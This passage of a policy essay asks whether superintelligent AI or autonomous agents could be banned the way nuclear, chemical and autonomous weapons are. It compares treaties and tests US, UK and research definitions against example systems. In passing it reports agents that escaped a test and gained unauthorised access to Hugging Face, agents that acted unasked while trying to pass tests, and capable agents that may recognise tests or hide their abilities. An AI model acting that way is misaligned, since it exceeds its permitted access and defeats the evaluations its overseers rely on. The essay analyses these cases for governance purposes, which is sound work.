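A ban on an actor would have to differ from the ban on a weapon. The NPT is mainly about who has the bomb, so it can let five countries keep theirs and still be useful. If a superintelligence would threaten its own makers, no group could safely own one, and exempting the leading countries would defeat the purpose. The ban would also have to cover training and internal testing, not just sale or transfer. Sobel said he would introduce a bill in September 2026 that would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and commit the government to seeking a worldwide agreement. He admitted that the bill might not produce one.

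Compliance ought to be easier in one respect, because a government gains nothing by building something that will turn on it. But that only helps if governments believe it will. Sobel writes as if it were certain that nobody will control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. A government that expects to keep control will see superintelligence as a weapon and want to build it first. Miotti himself reports that the Trump administration used export controls to keep foreigners away from two of Anthropic's models, which is how a government treats something it sees as a weapon, or at least an advantage. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could be controlled. Agents did things nobody had asked them to do, but they were far from superintelligent, and the ones that behaved worst were trying to pass a test.

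Both views can be right about different systems. A capable model that mostly does as its user says is a weapon for a user who wants one, and a more autonomous successor might be an actor. A tool-only regime would draw the line roughly between the two, but it would leave the first kind legal.

### The case for no counterpart

Horowitz, who directs the research centre Perry World House, and Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, give three reasons why AI has nothing like the bomb.

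The first is breadth of use. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and weapons are the most important application of nuclear technology in world politics. AI has uses in almost every part of the economy, and most of its military uses, such as software that helps officers make decisions, aren't weapons. Under the six tests, a ban would prevent too many benign uses.

The second reason concerns detection and control. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few countries can produce, so the countries that have them can act as what Horowitz and Kahn call an export cartel. AI's nearest equivalent is advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the best ones. It uses machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML, and most of the designs come from the American company NVIDIA. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of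 NVIDIA chips into China, Chinese firms may catch up, and better algorithms reduce how many chips a developer needs. A trained model is also software, which people can copy without limit.

The third is that the bomb's strategic value is all or nothing. Even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas the value of an early aircraft carrier or an early AI model depends on how well it performs.

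All three are good reasons not to treat AI as a whole like the bomb, but they have less force against a narrower target. The first is much weaker if the rule covers only fully autonomous, general, expert systems, because companies could still sell nearly everything they sell now, with coding agents the main exception. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge a gap in the third, since superintelligence, which they call an ambiguous and unproven concept, might have an all-or-nothing effect by giving its creator a lasting lead. They assume that the creator stays in charge. If Sobel is right, the effect would still be all or nothing, but nobody would hold the lead.

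The second reason is the hardest to answer. Miotti cites the same three companies but reaches the opposite conclusion, that governments could monitor a ban as they monitor nuclear programmes. He adds that large data centres use as much power as a small city and are easy to see from space. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to map the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025. But satellite images don't show whether the computers inside are training an agent or a translation service. Miotti also expects better chips and algorithms to make the resources needed for superintelligence too small to monitor, perhaps within a few years.

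The two sides agree more than they seem to, since both think that controlling chips gives governments some time and that this time will run out. Miotti wants to use it to get a treaty. Horowitz and Kahn mention using it to extend a technological lead or win more of the market, and they think nuclear-style projects waste effort.

They would replace the nuclear model with national and international standards for safe use, citing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization among their examples. These would set rules for each field without banning any type of AI. The FDA is an odd choice, though, because a company can't sell a new drug in the US until it has shown the agency that the drug is safe and works. A similar rule for highly capable agents would be about as strict as reactor licensing.

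### Learning from a comparison that fails

Hatz thinks critics of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons often miss how researchers use it. Her review describes several uses that don't depend on the two technologies being alike. The analogy gives people a vocabulary for talking about deterrence and stability, offers warnings from failed policies, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss because statesmen once took equally bold ones seriously. She also thinks it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

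Her conclusion is partly built into her method. She included only work that engages with a nuclear case and makes recommendations for AI, so people who find the analogy useless were unlikely to be in the sample. The defence is also modest, since it gives a reason to study the NPT but not to treat agency, or anything else in AI, like the bomb. Someone who wants a ban on agents still has to argue for it from how agents behave.

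In 1946 the US proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. In one of the reviewed studies, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Countries whose AI tools are behind those of the US might see a ban on advanced agents the same way, since it would stop everyone at a point where American companies lead. Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping others from getting the bomb.

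In another of the studies, Hickey draws on the treaty that removed American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles to argue that permitted and restricted AI systems should be made technically easier to tell apart, so that inspectors have something to check. Meeting the fourth test would then be a task for engineers rather than a question about what AI is like. A company could, for example, run its most capable models only on machines that physically can't send anything except text to a user's screen, and inspectors could examine the wiring. That would not stop a user from carrying out a model's plans by hand, and it would be useless for models that anyone can download. But for models on a company's own servers, it would create a visible difference between permitted and prohibited systems, which a tool-only rule now lacks.

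## How other weapons rules draw the line

Other weapons rules cover things that look the same whether or not they are legal. The chemical and biological weapons treaties ban substances based on their intended use, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran banned certain kinds of research. Diplomats in Geneva are trying to write rules for weapons that choose their own targets.

### Chemicals and germs: banning a purpose

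The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Article II counts every toxic chemical and the ingredients for making it as chemical weapons, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. The types and quantities must also fit those purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion.

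Whether chlorine counts as a chemical weapon depends on its intended use, and the amount held has to fit a legitimate purpose. Factories make tens of millions of tonnes a year, much of it for plastics, and waterworks use it to kill germs. Suppose a town of 100,000 people uses 20,000 cubic metres of water a day and adds two grams of chlorine to each. It needs 40 kilograms a day, so a stock of one or two tonnes is reasonable. An army depot with 200 tonnes and no water to treat would find its stock hard to justify. Even a cylinder that is legal at the waterworks becomes a chemical weapon once somebody intends to gas people with it.

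The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of these in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics. Governments must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of one of these in a year. The lists guide inspections, but under the treaty they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", and chlorine is not on any of them.

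Under this arrangement, an inventor can't escape the ban by making a new poison. Novichok nerve agents were on no schedule in March 2018, when somebody used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, but they were already illegal as weapons. Members added them to Schedule 1 the following year. Any new molecule on the list that the drug-design software produced would also be illegal if someone made it in order to poison people.

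The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked well against declared weapons. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. It has worked much less well against hidden intentions, as Syria shows. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it did not have to declare chlorine that it held for ordinary use. In January 2023 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Two cylinders would look normal at any waterworks, so an inspector who had seen them a week earlier would have had nothing to report. Any member can demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

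Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) uses a similar rule. Members may not hold germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Quantity is weaker evidence here, because a laboratory can grow a large amount from a small vial. The treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to found it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and the government admitted the military cause only in 1992. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the US rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets.

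### Iran: banning an activity

The NPT forbids non-nuclear members to manufacture a bomb but leaves it unclear how much design work counts as manufacturing. Section T of the 2015 deal between Iran and six other powers dealt with this by listing work that Iran would not do:

- designing, acquiring or using computer models that simulate a nuclear explosive device
- developing or using systems that set off explosives at many points at once, if suitable for such a device
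- developing or using high-speed cameras and flash X-ray equipment suitable for studying it
- developing or using neutron sources driven by explosives

The section banned the first and last items outright. Iran could have the other two if a commission of the deal's members approved them for non-nuclear purposes and their use was monitored. The drafters presumably allowed these exceptions because engineers also use such equipment to study ordinary explosives.

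An inspector who found a simulation of a bomb would know its purpose, but such simulations are hard to find. They use no uranium, so the IAEA can't detect them through its accounts of nuclear material. In December 2015, at least six years after the modelling, the IAEA concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were incomplete.

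Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said in 2017 that its tools for checking Section T were limited. Iran had promised declarations or access in other parts of the deal, but he saw no such promise in this section. Russia argued that the agency had no authority over Section T. The US left the deal in 2018, and Iran declared it over in October 2025, so Section T was never tested much.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

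The closest precedent for forbidding something because it acts by itself is the UN's talks on lethal autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that people define these weapons by what they do, not how they look. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike, and the person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone may leave the choice of target and the decision to attack to its operator, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

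The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives certain "fire and forget" guided missiles as an example of the semi-autonomous kind. The directive bans neither kind, but it requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and most new autonomous weapons must pass a review by senior officials.

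The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restrict all others. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that the ban on targeting people cover weapons whose target profile represents a person, or that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines uses nearly the same phrase. A landmine is a very simple weapon, but it attacks whoever triggers it without anyone deciding to attack that person.

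Under the restrictions, the remaining weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to normal service. A weapon searching for the bus's shape could still strike it, even though a person might know that it had changed back. A tank is a much safer target because it is unlikely to become a civilian object before the strike.

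### Why autonomy was hard to define

Governments could not simply ban weapons that act alone, because many already had some. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can attack on their own under a person's supervision, since incoming rockets leave too little time for someone to approve each shot. For some years, Britain defined autonomous weapons as only those with something like human understanding. No country had such weapons, so a ban using that definition would have affected nobody.

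The talks settled on a description in September 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the lawyer Aurel Sari, the description covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had required the components to be "functionally integrated".

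Sari shows why the change could matter. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery that could fire without it. The older wording excluded the station, but the station does operate together with the battery. The chair of the talks said the two phrases meant the same thing, which Sari doubts. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third machine attack, and these roles can change from hour to hour. Because the text refers to what a system is "capable of", it could cover parts that only might contribute.

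The word "select" caused as much trouble. In a separate article, Sari (2026) describes target selection as a process that narrows a pool of candidates in stages, so even a truly autonomous system doesn't do all of it. If a commander sends a missile to destroy tanks in a certain valley before noon, she chooses the kind of target, the place and the time, and the missile chooses the individual tank. Whether anybody "intervened" in the selection depends on which stage one looks at.

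In OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a Korean peace campaigner who attended the September session describes diplomats arguing over whether to write "the specific group of targets" or "group of specific targets". Pakistan, Brazil, Austria and the ICRC were among those who wanted the second, but the first won. Pakistan feared that under the first wording, a profile such as "people in uniform carrying weapons" might count as a specific group, so a machine that decided for itself who matched the profile could fall outside the rules. The campaigner imagines a farmer in a khaki shirt carrying a long tool, who might be matched to such a profile.

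### Human control and foreseeable effects

By then, many states were instead asking what people must still be able to do. A study by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the ICRC (2020) suggested that international limits could be based on human control. This avoids having to decide where autonomy begins. It also fits the laws of war, which bind people and governments but can't bind a machine.

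The December 2025 draft would have prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as those laws require. Whether a weapon passes this test depends partly on where it is used. A ship's gun that automatically shoots at anything approaching at high speed is fairly predictable in an empty sea and much less so beside an airport, although it is equally autonomous in both places. The draft would therefore have required states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. It would also have required that people be able to switch the weapon off in time, and that the weapon not significantly change its mission without them.

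But the meaning of "control" is also disputed. Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that an off switch is useful only if its operator has enough time to use it, and that limits set long before an attack can't replace judging the situation when it happens. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia also said autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war.

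In the September text, the phrase "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgement", with American support. According to OhmyNews, Egypt objected that a state might now claim to comply just by fitting a safety device. Ireland and Norway got a sentence added under which people must judge what measures the law requires and carry them out, however control works. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final text also lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These requirements would have let an outsider check whether anyone could foresee a weapon's effects, and the ICRC had called some of them essential in August.

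The treaty's members held a review conference in November 2026. The month before, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations, but the conference decides by consensus. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian, reports that Russia led the opposition and obstructed the talks from the first day, while the US hesitated to accept a binding treaty. The mandate that members agreed on uses the word "develop" because some delegations refused "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

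*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that experts now have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. After more than a decade of talks, there is still no specific ban on autonomous weapons, only the general laws of war. This failure shows how little states agree about what human control requires as a legal standard, but it doesn't prove that the standard can't work, since one government could have blocked even a perfect definition.

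### The three methods applied to AI

The table applies the three methods to cases from earlier sections. No court or inspector has decided any of them, so the answers are rough judgements.

| Case | Ban by purpose | Ban by activity | Requirement of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers make drug software search for poisons, to warn others | Permitted | Forbidden, if the list includes designing poisons | Permitted |
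| A poisoner gets advice from a chatbot | Forbidden, if anyone learns of the purpose | Forbidden, if the list includes such advice | Permitted |
| Officers approve AI-chosen targets in 20 seconds each | Permitted | Permitted, unless listed | Forbidden, if control must be informed |
| OpenAI's agents break out of a test and attack Hugging Face | Test permitted | Test forbidden, if the list includes it | Forbidden |
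| A company does whatever a question-answering system advises | Permitted | Permitted, unless listed | Unclear |

A ban by purpose would cover misuse, which a ban on agents mostly leaves alone, but it would be harder to enforce than the chemical treaty. A waterworks uses up chlorine at a known rate, so the size of its stock is some evidence of what the chlorine is for. Using a model doesn't deplete it, and one copy can help both a hospital and a poisoner. A ban by purpose would also do nothing about loss of control. OpenAI had a legitimate purpose, measuring its models' skills, but the agents caused harm by acting on their own.

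A ban by activity could apply before anyone had built a dangerous system. A regulator might prohibit training a model to pursue goals for weeks at a time, or letting models run AI research unsupervised, and approve exceptions as Section T did. Large training runs need so much computing power that outsiders have some chance of noticing them, which was not true of Iran's simulations. But Section T's drafters had 70 years of bomb design to draw on. AI researchers don't know which kinds of training lead to a system that escapes control, so any list would probably miss some dangerous kinds and include some harmless ones.

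A requirement of human control comes closest to tool-only proposals. The limits in the Geneva drafts have fairly obvious equivalents for AI agents, such as limits on how long an agent may run, which machines it may reach and how much it may spend. The sandboxed coding agent would already satisfy most of these, but the general agent with a bank account and a weekly report would not. Companies would argue, as some governments have, that an off switch or a plan approved in advance gives humans enough control.

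The rule about foreseeable effects may be the most useful part to borrow, because a regulator could apply it without first deciding what counts as an agent. But someone would have to predict what a system will do, and if Cohen and colleagues are right about agents that recognise tests, those predictions will be least reliable for the most capable agents. Neither rule would stop the poisoner, because he fully controls his chatbot and can foresee its effects.

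## Definitions proposed for AI, tested on concrete systems

Researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed several definitions of the AI that a law should forbid. Only two of the main ones include agency, and both come from researchers. The American and British bills of September 2026 define the forbidden AI by its abilities instead. The British bill refers to autonomy, but mainly in describing the skills and research that lead towards the forbidden system. Autonomy therefore has roughly the same role in that bill as uranium enrichment has in nuclear law.

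### Definitions that include agency

Cohen and colleagues define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time. A person may carry out the plans, so a system that only outputs text can still count. Under the ban the paper proposes, governments would choose the level of capability at which it applies. Regulators would monitor the resources needed to reach that level, especially computing power, because a capable agent might hide what it can do.

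The word "designed" may leave a gap. If a company trains a model to write good software and the model turns out to plan months ahead, the company can say it didn't design the model to do that. A court could answer that rewarding a model for results over long periods counts as designing a long-term planner, which is presumably how Cohen and colleagues would want the word read.

Aguirre pairs his ban on systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence with caps of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one. NVIDIA's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The cap on running a model therefore equals the output of about 100,000 such chips at full speed, and a cluster of that size would reach the training cap in about 116 days. Both caps apply whether or not a system acts on its own, so they also restrict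 the passive systems that the rest of his scheme treats leniently.

### Superintelligence as a level of ability

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it described as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) later quoted both phrases in a draft bill on data centres.

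Bengio signed the statement, although it would also ban a superhuman version of his own Scientist AI. The statement refers only to ability and does not exempt systems without goals. He may see no conflict, since the ban would end once scientists agreed that a design was safe, and Scientist AI is meant to be safe. But until then, a law that copied the statement would ban non-agentic superhuman systems as well as agentic ones.

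The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, published a draft treaty the following month. It defines superintelligence as AI whose thinking is so far beyond human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector can't look for that in a laboratory, so the working rules count computation:

- Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations is forbidden.
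- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations is legal under monitoring.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips must be in a monitored facility.

The last two limits complement each other. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a small hidden cluster could make little progress. Under the treaty, unauthorised training above the limits is also presumed to be aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove what a developer intended.

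The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. That limit, which does not refer to agency, would therefore stop companies from training new general chatbots even of GPT-4's standard. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from 3 September, defines a system as superintelligence if it "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if it could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

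The sponsors' release of 23 September, as reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a narrower category. The system must now exceed human performance across "most domains". The release no longer mentions easy modification or "undermining" the government. The sponsors' staff may have introduced some of these differences when they condensed the text. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which draws on a copy of the bill given to the Associated Press, still refers to the ability to "plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

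Leading models already match ordinary people on a broad range of written tasks, so the original wording, "match", could cover chatbots that millions of people use. The revised wording, "exceed", probably covers none yet, although a prosecutor could argue about which domains to count and whether to compare a model with an average person or an expert.

Neither version mentions autonomy, though Sanders does when he explains the danger. He asked the Associated Press whether people want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". His bill would forbid such a system even if it never acted independently.

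The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The sponsors would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

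The Los Angeles Times considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Another American proposal, a bill from Rep. Brad Sherman, comes closer to the distinction between tools and agents. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, published by Sherman's office, explains that the bill concerns the possibility that AI becomes a "creature" with its own objectives, not AI "as a tool in human hands." However, the bill is about research and assessment.

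### The British bill's forbidden system

Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI wrote its draft with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The government won't back the bill but is "exploring" narrower measures (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. This one still deserves close reading because it is the most detailed attempt so far to write a ban on superintelligence as criminal law.

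Section 3 of ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines the forbidden system as an AI that can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. These are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

This section forbids whatever could defeat the state, without mentioning autonomy, generality or human-level intelligence. That is close to the reason people fear superintelligence, but it also covers some systems that nobody would call superintelligent. Suppose a hostile government had an AI hacking program that could shut down every police radio network in Britain. The program could make the police ineffective and so damage national security, even though foreign officers chose the targets and the timing. It would fit the wording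 of the definition, though a court might refuse to call it superintelligence.

An amendment that Sobel had argued for earlier defined superintelligence more narrowly, as systems that "can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", as quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The hacking program would fall outside that definition because it does nothing autonomously. The campaign's definition therefore included agency in the amendment but not in the later bill.

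Section 3 would be very hard to apply before a disaster, because nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the British army, and a developer will always say that it couldn't. The drafters seem to have expected this, because the rest of the bill concerns three kinds of precursor: resources, skills and research. The minister must include computing power among the resources. Its suppliers would keep registers of their customers and report suspicious use, much as nuclear plants keep accounts of uranium. The definitions of the skills and research both depend on autonomy.

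### Where autonomy comes back

Section 5 lists four precursor skills: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring financial resources, and developing high-risk technology such as chemical weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can use that skill "independently". The draft counts a system as independent if the person involved is a formality, does not meaningfully direct the material steps, or only provides "resources, access, or execution at the direction of the system".

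That last phrase solves a problem that most definitions of agency don't. One of the six test systems, the superhuman question-answerer, never acts, because its user carries out its plans. Under section 5, the user's work doesn't count as human involvement because he is following the system's directions. The question-answerer can therefore acquire money independently, although it only produces text.

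Section 6 forbids the pursuit of automated AI research and development by systems acting with "material autonomy". A system acts with material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the research's aims, designs or methods, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage.

Any approval seems to be enough to meet this second condition in section 6, whereas section 5 doesn't count a person who is only a formality. A company could let AI systems run a whole research programme, have an employee click "approve" before each stage without reading the proposal, and argue that the systems lacked material autonomy. The drafters could close this gap by using section 5's wording in both places.

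Section 7 makes it a crime to develop the forbidden system, or to help develop it, whether intentionally or recklessly. It counts two activities as helping: work designed to materially improve a precursor skill, and the automated research that section 6 describes. Under section 17, an individual could go to prison for life, a company could lose a tenth of its worldwide turnover, and courts would have to order the model destroyed.

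Under the draft, it is no defence that the work was "intended to produce benefits of any kind", that it followed a voluntary code, or that it was an adjunct to other research. Applied to the forbidden system itself, this rule copies the NPT's approach to nuclear mining charges, which are illegal however useful the mine. But section 7 also applies it to the precursors. Suppose a security firm trains an agent to break into its clients' test networks to find their weak points. The agent can now gain access to networks without direction, whether or not their owners have agreed. Because the firm has deliberately improved a listed skill, under the draft it counts as helping to build superintelligence, despite its good purpose.

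The draft also has some cross-reference errors that a parliamentary committee could correct in minutes. For example, section 20 sets the penalty for ignoring the required training precautions, but it cites subsection 13(7), which places a duty on the minister, instead of subsection 13(9), which contains the offence.

### Results for the six test systems

No court or regulator has applied any of these definitions, so the results are rough judgements. They assume that the chat assistant, the coding agent and the general agent run on today's leading models, and that the question-answerer is far better than any of them.

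| Rule | Protein-design model | Chat assistant | Sandboxed coding agent | Self-driving car | General agent with a bank account | Superhuman question-answerer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Legal | Legal | Legal if its tasks are short | Legal | Forbidden if capable enough | Depends on its training |
| Aguirre's tiers and caps | Legal | Legal, with management | Forbidden without a proof of control | Legal | Forbidden without a proof of control | Legal by tier, probably over the caps |
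| October 2025 statement | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal until superhuman | Forbidden |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Depends on size | Illegal to train | Illegal to train | Legal if small or exempt | Illegal to train | Illegal to train |
| US summary, 3 September | Legal | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Legal | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| US release, 23 September | Legal | Probably legal | Probably legal | Legal | Probably legal | Forbidden |
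| US precursor list | Forbidden if it helps design weapons | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Legal | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| UK draft, section 3 | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal until it could defeat the state | Probably forbidden |
| UK draft, precursor skills | Restricted if it designs weapons | Restricted | Restricted | Legal | Restricted | Restricted |

"Restricted" in the last row means that improving the system in a listed skill could be a crime, while running it would stay legal.

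The self-driving car is the only system that no rule clearly forbids, although it has more autonomy than the chat assistant and the question-answerer. Every proposal is more lenient toward narrow systems like the car, whether its test is generality, breadth of domains or a list of skills. MIRI's draft would explicitly let the agency administering the treaty exempt self-driving vehicles.

EvolutionaryScale, an American company, reported that it used about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train the largest version of its protein-design model ESM3 in 2024, which is 7 percent over the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The model can't plan anything, but the treaty would forbid another company to train one like it without an exemption, because the limit is on computation and a biology model can use as much as a chatbot.

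Cohen and colleagues' definition forbids the question-answerer if its makers rewarded it for how its users' businesses did over the following years, because it would then prefer plans for their long-term effects. The definition allows it if they trained it only to estimate what would happen under each plan, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. The two versions could give the same advice to the same user, so an inspector would have to examine the training records to tell them apart.

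Aguirre's tiers give the strangest results, because they require a mathematical proof that nobody can yet supply for the coding agent in its sandbox, but put a vastly more capable question-answerer in a lower tier because it takes no actions. His caps on computing power correct this only if the question-answerer takes more than 10²⁷ operations to train. His requirement of meaningful human control might also forbid the question-answerer.

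The words "capacity to deceive" in the US precursor list count against the chat assistant, because any model that can write a convincing short story can also write a convincing lie. The sponsors may have meant deceiving people unprompted, which researchers can test for and which is a much better sign of danger. In the British draft, the same phrase that applies to the question-answerer also applies to the chat assistant. A chatbot that could talk a beginner through a break-in, with the beginner only typing the commands, has the hacking skill "independently".

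The definition of human manipulation is narrower. It covers only persuading people into actions that would foreseeably cause serious harm, and it excludes opinions and other conduct that human rights law protects. It would therefore not cover the AI that was more persuasive than champion debaters on British policy, or one that raised money for Save the Children.

The UK draft's list of skills also best describes the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face with nobody directing the steps. That matches the draft's hacking skill almost word for word. The agents were far from able to defeat a state or outperform all humans at everything, so section 3 and the 2025 statement would not have covered them. Running the test would have been legal even in Britain, because the offence concerns improving the skill. A prosecutor would have needed to examine the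 training runs that made the research model so persistent.

### A toxin-design tool with a person in charge

None of the six systems is as plainly dangerous as the drug-design software that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals' researchers changed to search for poisons. A person directed the software, and it could only print a list. It would be legal under Cohen and colleagues' definition because it plans nothing, and under the 2025 statement because it has one narrow skill. Aguirre's scheme would require a safety audit of it. The software was presumably far too small to reach either computing limit.

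The American precursor list would probably cover the software, since proposing new nerve agents seems to be a clear case of uplift to weapon design. The list doesn't depend on who directs it. But uplift has to be measured against what was already available. Von Csefalvay pointed out that the known nerve agents are already deadly enough, so a defendant could argue that 40,000 untested molecules helped nobody.

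The British draft is harder to interpret, but the altered software probably counts under it. A system has the skill if it can "independently design" a chemical weapon, and the draft refers to human direction over "the material steps" that lead to the outcome. If the outcome is a design, the material step is the search, and the software did all of it. Once the researchers had changed the scoring, anyone could have pressed a button and received the list. The researchers' choice of toxicity as the goal also sounds like meaningful human direction, which would exclude the software, but that reading seems to fit the draft's wording less well.

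If so, the researchers could face life imprisonment for helping to develop superintelligence, even though their program had no general intelligence. They deliberately improved a listed skill, and their purpose of warning an arms control conference would be no defence. The original drug software would remain legal, although it needed only a few hours' work to become the dangerous version, because the British draft has no clause on easy modification.

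### Parts of a better definition

Some of these failures come from asking one definition to do two jobs. A system that nobody controls and a tool that helps a poisoner are different dangers, and a single definition wide enough for both also covers a great many harmless products. The proposals contain most of the pieces for something better, and a drafter could combine them in four clauses:

1. **Capability.** The rule applies only to systems that reach a set level at listed tasks, such as breaking into defended networks, obtaining money and computers, or carrying out AI research.
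2. **Human control.** Nobody may build or run such a system if it can complete those tasks without a person meaningfully directing the material steps. A person who only follows the system's instructions doesn't count.
3. **Easy modification.** A system has any ability that the people with access to it could add within 30 days, at no more than 1 percent of what it cost to train.
4. **Dangerous knowledge.** Whatever its autonomy, nobody may publish a model, or open it to unvetted users, if it substantially helps people to make weapons that could kill thousands.

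The first clause excludes the car and the bidding bot, and the second borrows the best phrase in the British draft. The fourth is closest to the American precursor list, but it restricts who may use a model instead of banning it outright. Under that clause, researchers at a defence laboratory could still work on poisons, and the drug company could have given its warning.

The third clause needs the most care, because a simple loop turns a capable question-answering model into an agent. If the definition counts easy modification by anyone, every capable general model is already an agent and the permitted category of tools is empty. If it doesn't, a company can legally sell the model and the loop separately, and the buyer can combine them into a forbidden agent.

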